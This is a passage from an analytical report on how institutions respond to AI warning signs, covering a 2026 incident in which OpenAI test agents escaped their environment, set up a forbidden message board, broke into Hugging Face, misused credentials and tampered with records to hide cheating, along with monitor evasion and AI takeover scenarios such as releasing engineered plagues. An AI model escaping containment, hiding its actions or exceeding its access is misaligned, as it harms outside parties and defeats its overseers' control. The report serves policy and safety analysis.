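The table converts these delays into the number of times AI capability would double while people were still responding.

| Response | Delay | Doublings at 4 months each | Doublings at 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence of COVID-19 to first UK lockdown | under 3 months | under 0.75 | under 0.4 |
| Chernobyl to two conventions | 5 months | 1.25 | 0.6 |
| Three Mile Island to INPO | 9 months | 2.25 | 1.1 |
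| Ozone hole to Montreal Protocol | 2 years | 6 | 3 |
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 months | about 10 | about 5 |
| Emergence of COVID-19 to pandemic agreement | 5 years and 4 months | 16 | 8 |
| AI Act, proposal to first high-risk duties | 6 years and 8 months | 20 | 10 |
| First CFC warning to Montreal Protocol | 13 years | 39 | 19.5 |

With AI capability doubling every 4 months, a response as fast as the Chernobyl conventions would arrive in time if the warning sign came before AI reached 42% of the dangerous level. A response that took two years, like the protocol that followed the discovery of the ozone hole, would require a sign at 1.6% of that level, and one that took 39 months, like the AI Act, would require a sign at about 0.1%. A 13-year response would span 39 doublings, which would multiply capability about 550 billion times. No trend is likely to last that long,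 so a response that slow would almost certainly finish after the outcome was settled.

The fastest responses either used powers that governments already had or placed few demands on the industry that caused the danger. INPO was voluntary, and the Chernobyl conventions required governments to share information and offer help. In these cases, new binding limits on an industry took at least two years. By that standard, the 16-month response time in the first section is optimistic for a new law restricting AI developers, but reasonable for an official who already has the power to stop a release.

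### Selection and moving targets

These cases are a poor sample of all warnings. People remember Three Mile Island and Chernobyl because something went wrong, while hardly anyone remembers a fault that a company repaired the same week an engineer reported it. Governments have also sometimes signed treaties before any disaster, such as the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty. Institutions may therefore be better at responding to warnings than the famous cases suggest.

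But the table also leaves out responses that never happened, such as a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research, because they have no delay to measure. If half of all warnings led to a treaty after two years and the other half led to nothing, the average delay for completed treaties would be two years, which would mislead anyone who had just received a warning. The starting points are also partly a matter of choice, as the two figures for ozone show.

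A more basic difference is that AI improves while institutions respond to it, whereas none of the technologies behind the earlier dangers did. Soviet reactors were no more powerful in September 1986 than in April, and CFCs destroyed ozone in 1987 by the same chemistry as in 1974, so negotiators could spend years on a rule and it would still fit the danger. During the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its entry into force, capability that doubled every 8 months would have grown 29-fold, and capability that doubled every 4 months more than 800-fold. More capable AI can also help the people responding to it, but only if they adopt it quickly.

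The Covid-19 virus comes closest to being an exception, because it changed while governments were fighting it. The more transmissible Alpha variant appeared in England in autumn 2020, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry considered such a change entirely foreseeable. Advisers then repeatedly said that the biggest strategic risk was a variant that could escape immunity. When Omicron arrived in late 2021, governments still had no detailed plans for such a variant. Omicron caused a huge number of infections, and the inquiry concluded that the consequences would have been disastrous if it had been as severe as earlier variants.

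## How companies and governments reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" for OpenAI and for the world. The incident became the first real test of how companies and governments respond to such an event while AI keeps improving.

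OpenAI's agents were taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws when they went looking for the answers on other companies' computers. According to Chris Painter, the president of METR, OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which about 1,200 joined a message board they were not supposed to have and about 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Some agents found the board and refused to join in. Those that took part in the break-in obtained some private data and code from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

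### Ten weeks from first trace to disclosure

The agents had left traces for two months before the break-in, according to OpenAI and to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which describes OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event | Days since the first trace |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 0 |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | 14 to 19 |
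| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, and they decide that the evaluation need not stop | 46 |
| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after agents cause an outage | 54 |
| 11 July | Agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 65 |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests | 68 |
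| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 70 |

An internal team at OpenAI noticed the behavior within about two weeks, by the end of May. For roughly the next seven weeks, about three-quarters of the total time, OpenAI had the evidence but had not agreed on what it meant, which is the second of the four stages in the first section. After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI took one day to connect the activity to Hugging Face and another to tell the public.

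Part of the problem was that the people who had seen the message board did not handle the outage. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They fixed the security weaknesses they knew of and let the tests resume. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet and rebuilt the board.

The decision of 27 June is harder to explain, because the staff on call had traced the alert to agents using the board, and the break-in was still two weeks away. But a hacking test is supposed to produce alarming behavior, so an alert during one is easy to excuse. Staff also hadn't yet seen any harm outside the company. Their position fits Gwern's argument, in the sixth section, that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation.

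Hugging Face detected the intruders itself and disclosed the attack within a week, three days before OpenAI's alert. Its task was easier in one respect, because its staff did not have to wonder whether an intruder in their production systems was part of an exercise.

OpenAI found that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the tests. If the company had acted on what the internal team saw in May, it would have had about six weeks. Both estimates benefit from hindsight, since investigators now know which behavior to look for, but the difference between them suggests that OpenAI would have gained more from passing on what its staff knew than from better detection.

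Outsiders have examined only part of this record. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to look at the events of 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore covers the break-in but not the warning signs missed in May and June, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of those.

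### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened. It locked away the research model that had done most of the damage and stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then resumed this work in stages under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

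The company also reversed the burden of proof for stopping an activity. In June, an evaluation continued unless someone saw a good reason to stop it. Under the new rule, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, even if they have not agreed on what it means.

The rule depends on which alerts count as most serious, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the alert of 27 June would have qualified. The rule will also be hard to follow if most alerts are false. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

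Much of this monitoring relies on reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next major model, Astra, was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. The company called the decline serious but said that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, told senators that in 2025 people already could not fully understand one OpenAI model's reasoning. The safeguard that OpenAI has strengthened may therefore work less well on each new model.

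The release of Astra shows how much delay OpenAI was willing to accept. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 3 September, 27 days after its statement, OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of organisations and kept the model's strongest cyber capabilities for trusted testers. Ordinary subscribers were to get the model within days.

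It isn't clear how much of the slowdown the break-in caused. OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), although the incident had shown how urgent they were. The finding about Astra would have required some delay anyway. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a model from the same family misused credentials inside OpenAI's systems during a separate test on 19 July.

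According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. In her view, pacing means companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her comments, adds that nothing guarantees OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time in future. Several people who had led safety work at OpenAI had recently left.

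The pause was short compared with the pace of progress. If capability doubles every 4 months, two weeks is about a ninth of a doubling, so a competitor that kept working would have improved its systems by about 8%. A company can accept falling that far behind even if its rivals don't pause. The slowdowns that Amodei called for in September would put it much further behind, and neither company has shown that it would accept that unless its rivals slowed down too.

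### A kill switch for released models

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Companies that defied such an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

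Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it, the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems offered to other parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The breach began during a test, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. The EU's reporting rules may not cover that model either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

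Lawmakers have a reason to exempt tests from reporting rules. Developers need to provoke dangerous behavior under controlled conditions, and having to report every case would discourage them from looking for it. But a rule could exempt only what happens inside the test environment and require a report as soon as a model reaches a computer outside it.

A shutdown order would probably not have helped much in July. OpenAI could already stop its own tests, and it began doing so the day it started to understand what was happening. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports a related objection from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who thinks AI agents cannot yet seize computers and resist shutdown, so lawmakers should require monitoring instead. The record mostly supports him, though by 19 July the agents had administrator access to part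 of OpenAI's infrastructure. A tested way to shut everything down is an inexpensive precaution against agents that go further.

The bill's reporting rule would do more for the next incident. It gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident to the government, but this helps only if someone at the company recognises the event as an incident. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026), the legal writer Kevin Frazier objects that kill-switch proposals leave dangerously unclear who may use the switch, what it turns off and when its use is justified. An official who had to settle these questions during an emergency would lose much of the time the law was meant to save.

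State officials could act without a new law. In late August, about five weeks after the disclosure, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve documents.

### The alarm of September

About seven weeks after the disclosure, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human survival. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Amodei then published his call to slow down.

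The warnings revived proposals that had attracted little support. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They wrote that swarms of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

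President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said the fears of extinction were overstated. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that he thought companies could slow down if they wanted to, but that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Republican Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to take the lead in regulating itself.

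Trump and Johnson gave different reasons for doing nothing. A worse incident might persuade someone who thinks the danger is invented, but it wouldn't resolve Johnson's worry about what China would do while America waited. Senator Ruben Gallego challenged that worry at a hearing on 30 September, asking why a country that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents run free in its economy. China's internet restrictions are a good reason to expect it to control how people use AI, but they don't show that it would develop AI more slowly.

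The Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs held that hearing ten weeks after the disclosure. Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to appear. Hobbhahn told the senators, "These are our warning shots." The law professor Paul Ohm said that existing laws on negligence and unsafe products might already apply to OpenAI, but that the process of deciding this in court would be confusing. He asked Congress to consider making developers liable for serious harm that their agents cause, even if the developers had not been careless. The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI in California, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI said the suit had no merit.

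The alarm also came just as the House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after the November elections. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the elections as "essentially shut". In Kingdon's terms from the previous section, many people recognised the problem and several bills were ready, but the politics were not favourable.

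Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a bill requiring AI developers to build in an emergency shutdown that they would control themselves. He planned to use the quickest route left, unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects. The Senate blocked the bill that month. Even if it had passed, it would have changed little, because OpenAI could already stop its own tests in July.

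### After the elections

In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety rules, said that 81% of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety, but an advocacy group's poll is weak evidence of why people voted as they did. The result affects which bills get a hearing. House Democrats chose Lieu as chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post, and he wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive in January.

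By 30 November, the bill was still in committee. Another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. In its original form, it would also prevent states from adding their own requirements, such as audits and incident reports. Lieu says he would reject federal rules that stopped states from going further. One of the sponsors later published a summary of a version that would keep stronger state laws, but no new text of the bill had appeared.

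Trump remains the larger obstacle. He promised before the elections to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. So a bill that Lieu's colleagues can easily pass in the House next year might still fail without many Republican votes.

More than four months passed between the July disclosure and the end of November, about one doubling at the faster of the two rates in this report's examples. In the first section, a new law took 16 months, so Congress is not yet late by that standard. On that schedule, a response to the disclosure would be complete in November 2027, after four doublings. The Kill Switch Act could be faster. If it became law at the end of December, its detailed rules would be due by the end of March 2027, a little over eight months after the disclosure.

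### Mythos and the Medicare breach

The government moved faster in the spring, after Anthropic itself gave the warning. In April, the company limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this caused alarm in Washington. Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, five to nine weeks after the announcement.

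Trump's AI executive order asks companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, specified 90 days (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Three agencies are to design a secret test to determine which models qualify. The order also tells agencies to speed up the use of AI in cyber defense and to prioritize prosecuting attacks that use AI (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*).

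Companies can ignore the request for access. According to the order's text, quoted by NPR, that section cannot be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In early August, officials were still briefing companies on how the reviews would work, and had not decided how long the reviews would take or what they should find out. The order also applies to models headed for release, so it would not have covered the research model behind the July break-in.

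The Commerce Department took a stronger measure in June, using an existing law to put export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

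This was a crude use of the law, since a rule about foreigners also shut out American users. But it shows that the US government can take a leading model off the market within weeks. Creating new powers is usually the slow part of a response, and the government may already have more power over models on sale than the debate about kill switches implies.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September.

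The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach between two and four months after it happened. If AI capability doubles every 4 months, that delay is between half a doubling and a full one. OpenAI (2026) had said in a 28 July update to its first disclosure that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. That could be true even though the Medicare breach had already happened, because the statement ruled out only activity of that severity. But a breach of a government system can be an important warning sign even if it does little harm, and a company that ranks incidents by damage will report such signs late or not at all.

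Anthropic chose to publish its test findings in April, and a government response followed within about two months. The Medicare case also depended on a company's choice about disclosure, but had the opposite result. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many incidents. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed break-ins by their own models in the weeks after OpenAI did, so one company's openness may encourage others, though they may also have expected somebody else to find out.

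### What each view can claim

People who expect gradual progress to give society time to respond can cite this failure, which came early enough to learn from. The agents did limited damage, and OpenAI identified a plausible cause in its training, which had sometimes rewarded models for getting around the limits of their environment. The company changed its training and monitoring within weeks. This is roughly what supporters of releasing systems step by step expect to happen.

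The incident is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that harm comes from deployment, not development. A model that OpenAI never meant to release harmed another company during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running 10,000 agents with access to shared computers is already a kind of deployment. If so, deployment can begin before regulators or customers know a model exists, which gives them fewer chances to intervene than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

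The agents revealed dangerous behavior while they were still weak. Those who expect clear warning to come too late or never were wrong about this case if they meant that no weak AI would do this. The agents acted as soon as they could and left plenty of evidence, although Painter testified that they spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with records. Their attempt shows that concealment can appear well before an AI is able to take over anything, and its failure supports the critics who expect clumsy attempts before successful ones.

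Yudkowsky's prediction that people would dispute every sign has been more accurate. The breach met two of the eight conditions in the sixth section, since it was sudden and clearly the work of AI, but it hurt nobody, and within two months the president was dismissing the danger as a hoax. Soares predicted that warning shots would change little. That has been true of federal law so far, but not of OpenAI, which delayed its most advanced work. It is too early to judge his prediction for the next Congress, which has not yet met.

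The case for preparing in advance gets the most support, because the speed of each response depended largely on whether someone already had the power to act:

| Response | Time taken | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Announced with the finding of possible critical capabilities | A safety framework the company first published in 2023 |
| US government restricts two Anthropic models | Imposed and lifted within June | Existing export law |
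| Alabama subpoenas OpenAI | About 5 weeks after the disclosure | Existing powers of investigation |
| Trump orders voluntary early access | 5 to 9 weeks after Anthropic limited Mythos | Existing presidential authority |
| Congress passes a new law | Not done after 19 weeks | None yet |

The table overstates what preparation alone achieves, because some of these responses demanded less than others. A subpoena is a demand for documents, and the executive order makes a request that companies may refuse. OpenAI slowed a valuable product under its framework, but only for a few weeks, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

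Companies can also withdraw such commitments. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The only rule that made any developer slow down was OpenAI's own, which the company could change.

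## Could a small, sustained lead be decisive?

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected less careful developers to carry on. A company or country's lead is how many months of progress it is ahead of its nearest rival, and the more valuable that lead is, the more it gives up by pausing. If a lead of a few months could decide who controls the future, few leaders would risk it to be cautious.

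Bostrom calls an advantage of that size a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that a party's technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A party with this advantage may still be too cautious or too ethical to try, or it may try and fail.

Many people who expect gradual progress doubt that anyone will get a decisive advantage. They expect AI to spread as industry did in the nineteenth century, when several countries grew together and ideas moved between them through trade and theft. They say one project would have to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined to pull away from everyone else, and that if a leader became threatening, the others could unite against it.

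### Thirty years of progress in three

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the comparison with industry but argued that one project might still get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage. He assumed, following a remark by Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. On that assumption, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would be able to take over the world. He worried more about an AI with the wrong goals inside the leading project than about ambitious people.

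He begins by claiming that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Modern pilots in a dogfight against planes 30 years older would be limited only by their ammunition. He estimates that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910.

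If a lead equal to 30 years of ordinary progress would be decisive, then a 3-year lead would be enough if progress became 10 times faster, and a lead of about four months would be enough if it became 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how one project could get such a lead even if the rest of the world discovers far more ideas in total. Every project can use all public ideas, plus any it has discovered and kept secret. The project with the most secret ideas can therefore use more ideas than any other. If access to more ideas also speeds up research, its stock of secret ideas grows faster than any other project's.

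The leader would have to keep its secrets for a few years. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to be only slightly more common than today, because the same kinds of people would work in the same kinds of institutions. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. The leader also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive. The AI company DeepMind, for example, lost money for years while its parent company covered its losses. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades.

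He also thought rivals would find it harder to pool AI research than to join a trade embargo, because research depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face. A coalition that succeeded would become the leading project.

Some of the numbers in Kokotajlo's example are generous. The leader starts a year ahead and its lead narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. At 10 to 100 times the ordinary pace, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years of progress. It would equal 30 years or more only if progress were at least 60 times the ordinary pace.

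A reader objected that a German army sent back from 1939 to 1910 would have lacked the fuel and foreign trade it depended on. Kokotajlo replied that it could have seized western Europe and used its industry, but the reader doubted that the factories of 1910 could have supplied enough fuel or good enough steel. The reader also pointed out that the United States had roughly a 30-year technological lead over its opponents in Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. A technological lead is therefore less useful to a side that depends on others for supplies, or that wants to govern a country as well as defeat its army. AI could also help spies, so leaks might speed up along with everything else, and Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident that they wouldn't.

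### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo changed his mind because he realized he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, as research that everyone can use does in AI, the distance grows a little while the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

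Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, so the leader is 3 years ahead. If progress becomes 10 times faster, the rival gains 100 ideas a year and catches up in under four months. For the argument to hold, the leader would have to stay 3 calendar years ahead, which would take 300 secret ideas, or 30 years of progress at the ordinary rate. Kokotajlo concluded that this would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

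He therefore withdrew the argument. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive if progress were that fast, but he now saw a strong force that would make such a lead hard to keep. The outcome would depend on how much of the important research happened inside the leading project. He guessed that it would probably be enough for one company to be doing 30% of that research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

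Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company wouldn't have to fight the US government, because it might gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and some deception, perhaps after the company's own AI systems had gained control of the company. By then he had become more interested in points of no return, which society can pass without any one party being far ahead.

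### When one ability is enough

Kokotajlo treats technology as a single quantity, but an attacker may need to be ahead in only one area. Three years earlier, Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that an AI could take over once its best method of attack was stronger than humanity's defense against it. In his example, an AI becomes better at making biological weapons than people are at stopping them, and moderately good at logistics and manufacturing. It releases several plagues, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure.

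The example relies on attack being easier than defense. An attacker needs to succeed only once to get past the defenders, and one new disease can take millions of dollars to contain. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who agrees that attackers usually benefit from new technology first. But Schneier adds that society mostly wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it. Sotala's argument therefore requires attackers to become able to do that much damage.

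An AI that destroyed the economy would have to survive afterwards. As long as it ran on electricity from power plants that people operate, a plague would threaten it too. This dependence protects people less as they automate more of their infrastructure. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down might attack before it was sure it could rebuild.

How capable the AI must be also depends on its goal. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could use a plan that killed any number of people, while one whose goal is to make people now alive happy would need a subtler and more difficult plan.

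Sotala's argument makes a general index of AI progress less useful as a warning, because a system could be a few months ahead of its rivals on average but much further ahead in the one capability that matters. The same system could also be years away from being able to run a power grid, and the time until it can may be a better measure of how long society has left to respond.

### The arithmetic of leads

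If the leader is T months ahead and capability doubles every d months, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(T/d)

When capability doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as the follower. That ratio holds for as long as both sides keep growing at that rate, but the absolute gap widens, from 2 against 1 to 64 against 32 after five more doublings. If capability starts to double every three months and the follower stays six months behind, the ratio rises to four. If the follower instead stays at half the leader's level, the lead shrinks to three months. Kokotajlo had missed this distinction between a constant lead in time and a constant ratio of capability.

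Under superexponential growth, a lead that stays the same length in time can become a much larger advantage. The table shows a leader and a follower on the same growth path, six months apart. In one case, every doubling takes six months. In the other, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before.

| Months after the leader starts | Constant doubling: leader and follower | Accelerating: leader and follower | Leader's advantage if progress accelerates |
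|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 times |
| 12 | 4 and 2 | 4.9 and 2 | 2.4 times |
| 18 | 8 and 4 | 17 and 4.9 | 3.5 times |
| 24 | 16 and 8 | 148 and 17 | 8.6 times |

No real system would follow the accelerating curve for long, and nobody knows how large a multiple would be decisive. Having AI that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't make a country twice as likely to win a war. Still, the table shows that a lead too small to matter under steady growth could quickly start to matter if growth accelerates, and that a follower who measured the gap only in months would see no change.

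### How large the leads are

The leading American companies are close together. On Epoch AI's benchmark index, OpenAI's best model scored 159.4 in May 2026, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the other three companies were two to four months behind OpenAI. The order is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap heavily and companies have stronger models they haven't released.

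Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were not much further behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by three months on average. For the first months of 2026, the estimated gap was four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so converting scores to months gives only a rough estimate.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. In May 2026, the US government's testing center, CAISI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and included some that weren't public.

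The gap in hacking ability between China's open-weight models and closed models has narrowed. Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead might have collapsed. Later hacking tests, described by The Decoder, showed that Kimi K3 was still well behind the leading American systems.

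Reports from the autumn disagree about whether the gap between US and Chinese AI is narrowing. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Both can be true, since a few percent on a benchmark may take many months to gain.

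In the examples used throughout, capability doubles every 4 or 8 months. The gaps then correspond to these factors:

| Follower | Approximate lag | Leader's advantage if capability doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other leading American companies | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Best open-weight models | 4 months | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months | 3.4 times | 1.8 times |
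| DeepSeek V4 Pro, by CAISI's estimate | 8 months | 4 times | 2 times |

A lead can therefore shrink in months while growing in capability. If China's lag fell from 8 months to 5.5 while the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4, American capability would go from 2 times China's to 2.6 times.

The gap in computing power is much larger than any of these. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By 27 November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, 18 times Horinger's capacity.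 Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will grow to only 141,000 by early 2028.

A comparison of two data centers can't represent whole countries, and several companies share Colossus 2, but national production is also lopsided. Somala and Bye (2026) project in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's shortage of fast memory to ease by 2028, with Nvidia's advantage falling from 73-fold to 11-fold. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period.

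Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite this, partly because following is cheaper than leading. They can learn from published methods and may be able to train their models on the outputs of better ones, which is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons China may fall further behind.

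Chips may also matter more once AI does most of the research. A company could then add researchers by running more copies of its model, and one with 14 times as many chips could run about 14 times as many copies. If that happens, today's gap of several months is a poor guide to future gaps.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could grow until it produced nearly everything. If all countries grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share of world output would stay the same. But if AI and robots did the work, more output would pay for more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. The bigger economy would then grow faster. Most economists, however, don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

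In Forethought's equation, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one bloc starts with an output of 60 and another with 40, and they don't trade. By the time the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached 60. When the larger reaches 480, the smaller has only 96. The larger bloc's share has gone from 60% to 83%, even though neither bloc made a breakthrough that the other lacked.

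For a small lead to be decisive, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the rest of the world could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and together with its allies it already produces more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%. Cutting off trade would be expensive at first, because no country makes everything it needs, but an economy that doubled every year would soon make up the loss.

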